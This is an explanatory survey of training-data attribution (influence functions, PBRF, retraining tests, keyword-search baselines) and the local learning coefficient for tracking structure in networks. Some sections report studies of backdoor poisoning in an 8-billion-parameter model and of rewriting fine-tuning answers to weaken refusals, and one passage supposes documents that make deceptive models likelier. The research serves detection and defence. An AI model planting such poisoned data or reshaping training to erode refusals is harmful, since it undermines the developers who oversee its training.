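In this study, a score of 1 means that another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries the team plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. Typical behaviours therefore seem to draw on many documents. Deleting the top few would probably change little, and deleting thousands would bring back the first-order error.

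Influence also fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training sequence came in the opposite order from those in the query, for example when a text mentioned the answer before the question.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. They analyzed only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's weights, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also never retrained a model to check whether the scores predicted the result. Retraining would have been too expensive, and they had reason to expect a poor match.

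### Why the formula fails for neural networks

The derivation assumed that the loss has a single lowest point, that training had reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually break all three assumptions. Koh and Liang nevertheless reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network that had not finished training. But *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) found a significant correlation only for a small network on the digit images, and the correlation fell sharply as networks grew.

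In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining by dividing it into five parts.

- **Warm start.** Leave-one-out retraining normally begins from untrained weights, while the formula follows a small shift from the trained ones. With many equally good minima, these can end in different places. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), but from (2, 0) it ends at (2.5, 0.5).
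- **Proximity.** Damping works like a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, continuing without z also finishes the job. Suppose that in the three-number example training stopped at w = 1.5. Continuing without the 0 takes w to 3, but 0.5 of that rise would have happened with the 0 still in place.
- **Linearisation.** This is the first-order error from before.
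- **Solver error.** The methods that compute H⁻¹q give only an approximate answer.

Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts made up most of the mismatch on every task they tried, from image classification to a small language model. They call these three parts gaps because each comes from comparing the answers to two different questions. Only the last two parts are errors in the calculation, and for most of the networks they were at least ten times smaller.

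### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues then identified what the scores estimate well. They estimate how the finished network's behaviour would change if someone made the network slightly worse on this one example while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they are now.

They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises the sum of three terms:

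- the average difference between the new outputs and the finished network's outputs on the training data, measured by a quantity called the Bregman divergence;
- minus 1/n times the loss on z, so that a higher loss on z counts as an improvement;
- (λ/2) times the squared distance between the new weights and the finished ones.

For the squared loss used above, the Bregman divergence is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The network's own outputs replace the original training targets, so the finished network is the minimum by definition, even if training stopped before converging. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the usual score, with damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the exact influence for this new objective.

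The three-number example shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. With strong damping (λ = 1), the influence function predicts that removing the 5 moves w from 2 to 1.5. The PBRF gives 1.4, but retraining gives 0.5.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They removed single examples at random and compared the predicted change in test loss with three measured ones. The table gives the correlations for classifiers of digit images, where 1 would be a perfect match:

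| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure comes from only about 20 removals, so the individual values in the two retraining columns are unreliable. For example, the −0.55 becomes 0.01 if the comparison uses ranks. But the contrast with the last column is too large and consistent to be chance. It also helps explain Koh and Liang's 0.86. They started retraining from the trained weights, used a network with just 2,616 parameters, and tested the 100 most influential examples instead of random ones.

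This reading is now common. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, treats it as the standard account for neural networks. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF rather than against retraining. Grosse and colleagues had done the same with their 810-million-parameter model and found that EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slow step-by-step method did, while gradient similarity did worse. The passages that gradient similarity ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

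A good match with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the result is useful. A developer deciding whether to filter some documents out of the next training run needs to know how retraining without them would change the model, and the theory that justified the formula also showed that it was not designed to predict this. A commenter on Fabien Roger's post about these results pointed out that learning an example and later unlearning it is not the same as never having seen it. Grosse and colleagues also expected the method to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

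### Why Roger Grosse still finds them useful

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, wrote *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* after Grosse explained his hopes for the method to him. The post combines Grosse's intuitions with Roger's opinions, and Grosse does not agree with all of it.

The main reason it gives is practical. The PBRF is related to what people want to know, and influence functions estimate it with a small fraction of the compute that retraining takes. Few other methods can estimate the effect of single examples in a large network, and those have roughly the same problems. Grosse also told Roger that the exact strength of the damping penalty did not affect the results much, which is reassuring because researchers have to choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

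Bae and colleagues, including Grosse, add that many uses don't need exact leave-one-out effects. To find mislabelled data, for instance, it is enough for the bad examples to rank near the top. When the team changed 10% of the labels on the digit images, the 10% of images with the most influence on their own predictions included about 60% of the mislabelled ones. Checking the same number of images at random would have found 10% of them. The team also argues that ignoring the effects of extra training is an advantage, since these have nothing to do with the example in question.

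*If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* also discusses how influence functions might help safety if they proved reliable. They could help identify examples that would make adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make a model fail) more efficient. Because the scores can be split by layer, they might also help developers choose which parts of a network to freeze during fine-tuning, so that training changes a model's motives and not just its choice of words. Roger presents both uses as speculation.

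One prediction from influence functions held up outside the method's own tests. Grosse and colleagues' finding about word order implied that a model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and separate experiments on language models confirmed this. However, the prediction concerns a general pattern of learning, not the effect of any particular document.

A later paper gives the scores a second justification. Training is random, so one dataset can produce a range of models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse, 2025) studies how that range shifts when the data changes. It shows that influence functions are a limiting case of following a small change in the data through every step of training, and the derivation does not require a convex loss. This ties the scores to the training process again, at least for averages over many runs.

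Roger concluded that influence functions are good for forming hypotheses about how changing the data would change a model. At the time, he saw no strong evidence that they could reliably predict the result, and he hoped someone would remove the high-scoring examples from a training set and retrain. Several groups have now done this with language models.

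## Whether influence scores pick out the right training data

The direct way to check attribution scores is to change the training data according to the scores, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. In a large model, one document's effect is usually too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs. Researchers therefore change many documents at once, or study a behaviour whose source in the data they already know.

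### The linear datamodelling score

Park and colleagues tested TRAK using random halves of the training set, and their test has become the standard way of changing many documents at once. It produces the linear datamodelling score, which is the correlation between two rankings of the random subsets. One ranking is by the total of the attribution scores of each subset's examples, and the other is by the average output of models trained on that subset. Researchers average this correlation over many queries. A value of 1 means the attributions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they did not help predict the order.

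Suppose that documents A, B, C and D have influence scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2. The predicted totals are 5 for the half AB, 4 for AC and −1 for BD. If models retrained on each half show the behaviour most strongly for AB and least for BD, the predicted and actual rankings match and their Spearman correlation is 1. If AB and AC swap places in the actual ranking, the correlation drops to 0.5.

Randomness in training lowers the score even when the attributions are right. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect:

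measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance in outputs due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations shrink in a similar way. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, λ was about 3.4, so a flawless method would appear to score only 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles, λ was 0.39, and it would appear to score 0.85 with one model and 0.96 with five. Results from different experiments are hard to compare without correcting for this noise. Vary and colleagues make the correction with as few as two models per subset.

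Adding up scores also ignores the combined effects of documents, a limitation that *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) examines. If two documents state the same fact and either one is enough to teach it, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both removes the fact. Adding individual scores cannot predict both results. The test also uses random subsets, so it mostly measures whether the scores rank large mixtures of data correctly, rather than whether the ten highest-scoring documents a developer might read are the right ones.

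For one such test, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 500 small GPT-2 models from scratch. For models too large for that, it suggests the tail-patch score, which trains the finished model a little more on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the queried output becomes more likely. The two measures agreed closely for nearly all the methods compared. But training a little more on a document is closer to what influence functions already estimate than to leaving the document out from the start.

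### Planting or removing a known property

In the other kind of test, researchers know the source of a behaviour and check whether it ranks near the top. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned language models on fictitious facts, which the models could not have learned anywhere else. Attribution got worse when the data contained redundant or distracting documents. The relevant evidence was also in a small part of each document, so the usual practice of averaging scores over the whole document obscured it with noise.

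In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, but they removed a property from the data instead of planting one. They split a corpus into sentences with the property and sentences without it, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without it. If only the first model showed the behaviour, it had presumably learned the behaviour from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

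In the grammar experiments, the property was one of four sentence patterns. The researchers tested each pattern with pairs of sentences, one correct and one faulty, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Removing sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training data cut the largest model's accuracy on that pattern from 75% to 50%, which is chance. The researchers kept the pairs that the full model passed and the model trained without the pattern failed. They scored five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the faulty one, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern.

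They compared three treatments of curvature: K-FAC, gradient similarity (which ignores curvature), and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the shortened gradients of the training examples and queries. The table gives the average share of the top ten that contained the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Pattern | Correct / faulty example | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
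|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 20% | 12% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, which is some evidence that a good curvature correction helps. TrackStar's correction did worse on questions than no correction. The 86% comes from only 69 sentence pairs, and the team trained each model once.

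Facts were harder to trace. For each fact the full model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by less than four percentage points. That left 52 facts to trace in the main corpus and 261 in a separate model trained on Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the main corpus, and 26% for Wikipedia.

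### What the other top-ranked sentences were

Most of the grammar sentences that lacked the target construction were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but "his" agrees with "boy". For words such as "anymore", some top-ranked sentences contained a negation but no such word.

For facts, K-FAC mostly found sentences that named only one of the fact's two entities. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences named just one, for instance Paris without France, and 19% named both. Some sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country, or with none. 22% had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

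Some of these may not be mistakes. Sentences that name only Paris are far more common than sentences that name both Paris and France, and they may make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital. If so, the influence scores are right about the cause, and the test defines a hit too narrowly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides some support for this in grammar, where deleting the most influential sentences outside the target pattern lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of random sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run a similar deletion test for facts.

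### Keyword search as a rival

BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query, gives rare words more weight, and does not use the model. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, where K-FAC scored 30%.

BM25's perfect score was nearly guaranteed. Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, so any sentence with "himself" counted as a hit. Because the correct and faulty test sentences differed only in the pronoun, subtracting one score from the other turned BM25 into a search for that pronoun. K-FAC's result is still unimpressive, because it missed most of what a word search would find. Even its hits were literal matches, since 96% of them contained the same pronoun as the query.

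BM25 matched the best influence method on questions but did worse than it on the other two patterns and on facts. Subtracting the incorrect sentence hurt BM25's results on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only a search for France, which treats every sentence about France alike. BM25 did substantially better with the correct sentence alone. Developers would usually have to do the same, because they rarely have a matching faulty output to subtract.

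Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which influence methods did poorly at tracing facts to training texts. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it had not already learned, and BM25 found the sources better than TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar but reported that BM25 was better at retrieving texts that state a given fact. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

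Influence methods do win some of these comparisons. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) tested how well several methods could find the examples that expressed a given fact among 5,473 training examples. The top 50 results from BM25, a keyword search method, contained 35% of them on average, while two gradient methods found about half. The gap was wider when the task was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one, BM25 scored 0.29 and the two gradient methods 0.63 and 0.66. Toxic texts need not share any particular words, which may be why keyword search did worse. But DataInf, a third gradient method that also approximates the inverse Hessian, scored only 0.15.

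### When the same data gives different models

Part of the apparent difficulty with facts may come from the test itself. Sindlinger and colleagues' full and filtered models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders. In the main corpus, the full model got 52 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse happened for 30 facts. For Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. If chance changes answers equally often in both directions, it could account for more than half of the facts that the influence methods had to trace, and no method can find a source for a chance difference. The researchers explain the reversals differently. Once the sentences about Warsaw are removed, "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much each explanation contributes.

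Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how the distribution of possible models changes with the data, and they argue that the definition of influence should include this randomness. The usual averaging over runs captures only the shift in the mean, but an example can also change how much the models vary or some other feature of their distribution.

In a small regression problem, two neighbouring data points had different kinds of influence. Removing one shifted the average prediction the most, while removing the other changed the average modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across training runs. The paper's method also picked out handwritten digits whose removal should change the spread much more than the average, and retraining confirmed this.

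Such effects could matter for safety, where rare outcomes count. Suppose a group of documents raises the chance of a training run producing a deceptive model from 1% to 5%. The average behaviour over many runs would barely change, so a score based on that average could rank those documents low. But the experiments that support the method used models far smaller than language models, and nobody can train a frontier model enough times to measure the distribution of outcomes directly.

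### Different questions, different rankings

How much a training example contributed has more than one answer, even without randomness or approximation. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices: how to measure the behaviour, what to do to the example, and how the model then responds, for example through one gradient step or complete retraining.

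They tested these choices on a simple classifier for images of clothing, whose loss has a single minimum, so that they could calculate the effects accurately. Deleting examples produced a different ranking from giving them extra weight. The ranking by the effect of one gradient step was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect after the model settles at its new minimum. Measuring the effect on the query's logit (the raw score a model gives an answer before turning scores into probabilities) instead of its loss also changed the order. None of these rankings is wrong, because they measure different effects.

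The choice of measure had a large effect in a backdoor test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on science questions that included some poisoned examples, which paired a trigger in a certain context with a wrong answer. Other examples paired the trigger in harmless contexts with the right answer, so a method could not pick out the poisoned examples just by finding the trigger. After training, the attack worked on 81% of the prompts meant to set it off.

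TracIn's AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples was 0.48 using the average loss over the whole response and 0.87 using the logit of the answer token, compared with about 0.1 for random selection. Averaging probably dilutes the signal, as Yu and colleagues found in training documents, because only a small part of the response carries the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of examples in the logit-based ranking and retrained, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. The AUPRC of TRAK and the other two gradient methods stayed near 0.2 or below with either measure.

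No single measure was best for everything. In a test on images, 20% of which were mislabeled, switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered a standard influence function's AUPRC from 0.54 to 0.42. To use the answer logit against a backdoor, a developer also has to know which answer the backdoor produces.

The question gets harder still when a model's behaviour affects what it learns from next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example can then change the later training data, an effect that attribution based on a fixed dataset leaves out.

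The methods disagree, as one would expect with so many possible questions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 of them using 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, which relied on gradients, the model's internal activity, the similarity of text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. So even where BM25 does as well as an influence method, it is probably not finding the same documents. The comparison involved no retraining, so it cannot show which family is closer to the truth.

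### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Developers who find influential examples still have to decide what to do with them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried three options in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They scored the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took equal-sized groups from the top and bottom of the ranking. One example predicted to help abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply said that a fictional character has none. One predicted to harm it confidently compared two pieces of music that the model might not know.

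Influence scores are supposed to predict how deleting or upweighting training examples will change a model. But when Luo and colleagues deleted the chosen examples or doubled their weight and retrained, abstention changed erratically and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting worked much better. The team kept each chosen question and replaced its answer with one that either abstained or answered anyway. Abstaining answers made the model abstain more, and the others made it abstain less, in both cases by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, although the formula does not predict the effect of a new answer. A simpler method chooses examples with a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks whether a question is unanswerable.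 Rewriting those examples worked about as well for weakening abstention but did little to strengthen it, probably because many of them already had abstaining answers.

The results for refusing harmful requests were similar. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals. Higher is safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841:

| Change to the examples | Predicted helpful | Predicted harmful | Random |
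|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones made it slightly safer, the reverse of what the scores predicted. The large effects came from rewriting answers to discourage refusal, but using influence to choose which examples to rewrite did not always add much. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting the "helpful" examples this way lowered the model's score from 0.79 to 0.33, and rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.35.

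Deletion failed here, yet it nearly eliminated Li and colleagues' backdoor. One likely reason is that the poisoned examples were the backdoor's only source, whereas a model can learn to abstain or refuse from many parts of its data, including examples that remain after deletion. If so, deletion guided by influence scores should work best against behaviours with a small, separate source. Rewriting examples can change more widespread behaviours, but less precisely. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the "helpful" examples to encourage refusal, the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

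## The local learning coefficient: measuring how complex a solution is

Influence functions need an invertible Hessian, so researchers add damping to handle flat directions, in which the weights can move without raising the loss. Singular learning theory instead studies these directions. If a trained network has many of them, the data constrains its weights only loosely, and in that sense the solution is simple. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a solution is in this sense. Its supporters hope that tracking it during training will reveal changes inside a model that do not yet show in its behaviour.

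### Volume instead of curvature

Near a minimum of the loss, the share of weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. The exponent λ is the LLC, and is unrelated to the λ used for damping. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the LLC from a coefficient that Watanabe had defined for a model's whole weight space.

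For a loss of w², the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. They make up a share √ε, or ε^(1/2), of all weights between −1 and 1, so the LLC is 1/2. For w⁴, the share is ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Because w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, its Hessian there is the same as for a completely flat direction, which would have an LLC of 0.

With two weights and a loss of w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum is a cross and not a point. The share works out at √ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm changes much more slowly than √ε, so the LLC is again 1/2. Ordinary parameter counting gives a different answer. In classical statistics, where the data pins down every weight, the exponent is d/2 for a model with d weights, which here would be 1. That is correct for w₁² + w₂² but not for w₁²w₂², which has far more low-loss weights around its minimum:

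| Loss | LLC | Share of weights with excess loss below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 10% | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 32% | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 33% | 5.6% |

A loss like w₁²w₂² can arise when two parts of a network do the same job. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model whose output is a + b − ab, where the right answer is 1. If a and b are both 1, setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, so testing each weight separately would suggest that neither matters. But setting both to zero makes the output zero. The squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², which is w₁²w₂² with w₁ = a − 1 and w₂ = b − 1.

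The LLC, λ, is also about how many more bits we need to specify the weights each time we halve an already small ε. Unlike curvature, the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, such as doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it.

A solution with a low LLC is simple for a particular network to represent, but it may not be simple in general. Lau and colleagues constructed a model whose single weight blends a very simple function with a random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2 and the table has an LLC of 1/16, so the table is simpler by this measure. They suspect that this mismatch is less of a problem in real networks, but they have not proved it. A low LLC therefore does not guarantee that a person would find the solution simple, let alone that it is harmless.

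### Free energy and sudden switches

A Bayesian learner gives every region of weight space a probability, which changes as data comes in. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. For n training examples, Watanabe's theory gives the approximation

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n,

where the loss is that of the best weights in the region. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Inaccuracy costs more and more as data accumulates, while the cost of complexity grows only with the logarithm of n.

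Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.3 and an LLC of 1, and a complex one has a loss of 0.2 and an LLC of 5. With 100 examples, their free energies are

- simple: 100 × 0.3 + 1 × 4.6 = 34.6
- complex: 100 × 0.2 + 5 × 4.6 = 43.0

so the learner favours the simple solution, by odds of about 4,500 to 1. The two are level at about 215 examples. By 400 examples the odds are about 9 million to 1 in favour of the complex solution. Almost all the probability has moved from one region to another over a fairly small range of n, and the LLC of the favoured solution has jumped from 1 to 5. Theorists call this a phase transition, and it is the reason for watching the LLC: a sudden change in it may mean that the network has switched to a different kind of solution.

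A Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of training examples. Of two equally accurate solutions, the one with the lower LLC should therefore generalise better.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator that Lau and colleagues developed instead disturbs the trained weights at random, with a preference for low loss, and measures how much the loss rises. It has four steps:

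1. Define the local posterior. Give each setting θ near the trained weights θ* a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²). The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps θ close to θ*.
2. Draw samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at θ*, repeatedly take the step θ(next) = θ(now) − (η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the loss + γ(θ(now) − θ*)] + noise, where the noise for each weight has variance η. Each gradient uses a small batch, so a step takes about as much computation as a training step.
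3. Average the loss over the samples, leaving out the early ones, and subtract the loss at θ*.
4. Multiply the result by nβ.

For the loss w², with γ small enough to ignore, the local posterior is a bell curve and the average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value. For the loss w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The theory defines the LLC inside a small ball around the minimum, and the estimator replaces the ball with the pull towards θ*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both versions give the same number for suitable values of γ, but they have not proved this or worked out which values are suitable.

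### How a bad setting gives a wrong number

The researcher has to choose the temperature (through β), the localization strength γ and the step size η. For a valley with curvature a, Ji and colleagues give the exact value that perfect sampling would produce:

estimate = ½ × nβa / (nβa + γ).

The true LLC is 0.5 for any positive a. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.48 for a steep valley (a = 2) but only 0.05 for a shallow one (a = 0.01). In a network with many shallow directions, the estimate would leave out most of what those directions contribute to the LLC.

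Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, following Watanabe. A smaller β means a higher temperature, so the loss constrains the samples less. If nβ were 10 instead of 1,000, the estimate for the steep valley would fall from 0.48 to 0.08. At a lower temperature, the estimate counts more of the shallow directions, but the sampler has to take smaller steps.

**Localization strength.** If γ is 100,000, the samples barely leave θ* and the estimate for the steep valley is 0.01. If γ is too small, the samples can move into other valleys. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a value that lets the samples cover the whole valley without reaching neighbouring ones, which is sensible but hard to check in a large network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and proposes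 a different measure of volume that needs fewer samples.

In the steep valley, with γ negligible, a step size of 0.001 doubles the estimate to 1, and any step size above 0.002 makes the samples diverge. With very small steps, the samples may not spread out before the run ends, which makes the estimate too low.

The estimate can be negative when θ* is not at a minimum, although the LLC itself cannot. For example, if the loss is w² and training stopped at w = 0.1, the samples move to weights with a lower loss than the starting point, and with nβ = 1,000 the estimate is about −9.5. This is a practical problem because large models are rarely at a minimum. The Bayesian influence function and susceptibilities also rely on samples from a local posterior, so these sampling settings affect them too.

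### Networks with known answers

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed well with these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when the researchers had to find the minimum by ordinary training. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, said on AXRP that this surprised him. He also warned that deep linear networks are special, and less degenerate than real networks in some important ways.

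Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on other models whose learning coefficient is known. For a small linear network, the estimates followed the predicted curve as the rank changed but were somewhat low. For polynomials with adjustable coefficients, they were well below the expected d/2. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to between −1 and 1 makes some polynomials indistinguishable, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of these inputs are tiny, so changing their coefficients has little effect on the loss, and the estimator misses such shallow directions.

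The true local learning coefficient (LLC) of an ordinary network is unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, but their estimated LLCs still differed, and settings that produced higher test accuracy also produced lower estimates.

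### Stages of development in small transformers

Murfet and his colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters into four or five stages. The model first learns which tokens tend to follow each other, then learns longer phrases, and later forms induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Murfet said on AXRP that the stages are mostly not visible in the loss curve. Someone who already knows about them can find small bumps, but couldn't reliably interpret the bumps without the other results. He attributes this to the network learning many things at once. While one part is forming a new circuit, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling smoothly. Preliminary results on GPT-2 small, which has around 160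 million parameters, showed similar stages.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced a refined LLC for studying local changes. It disturbs only one part of the network, such as a single attention head, and holds everything else fixed. It can also measure the loss on a particular kind of data instead of the training mix.

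The researchers measured the refined LLC of each attention head in a two-layer transformer throughout training. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated, and heads that did the same job developed similarly shaped curves. Clustering the curves automatically reproduced the grouping the researchers had made by studying what each head does. In the second layer, heads with a high refined LLC tended to have memorised many phrases, while heads with a low refined LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

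Two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on the training mix, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn. The examples where disabling the suspected code head harmed predictions most contained more punctuation and special characters, as the LLC measurement had predicted. This is a success for the tool, because an independent method confirmed the prediction. Wang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of the LLC values in transformers, but have reason to believe that the order of the heads is right.

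### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Grokking is a natural test for the LLC because the training loss changes very little while the solution changes a lot.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained a small two-layer network to add two numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They calculated the LLC from the training data only, yet it closely followed the loss on held-out data, rising to a peak while the network was still memorising and falling as the network began to generalise. A simpler measure of curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, did almost the same until grokking was over. After that, the LLC continued to fall while the curvature rose. The LLC was therefore measuring something besides curvature,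 but it added little to curvature for detecting the transition.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC in such networks. Experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to the network's width. Networks of every width tested generalised, so a high LLC does not by itself indicate memorisation. But the formulas do not yet clearly predict the fall in the LLC that the experiment found during grokking. For the experiment's network of 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for the generalising solution gives about 81,000, while the upper limit for the memorising one is about 27,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is calculated with the first layer frozen, and a trained network may in effect use fewer neurons than it has.

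Predicting when a network will grok is harder. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same kind of task, and 168 grokked. He tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long the transition took. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In a second experiment, on toy models of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the transitions, and he judged the result inconclusive.

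### Training is not Bayesian sampling

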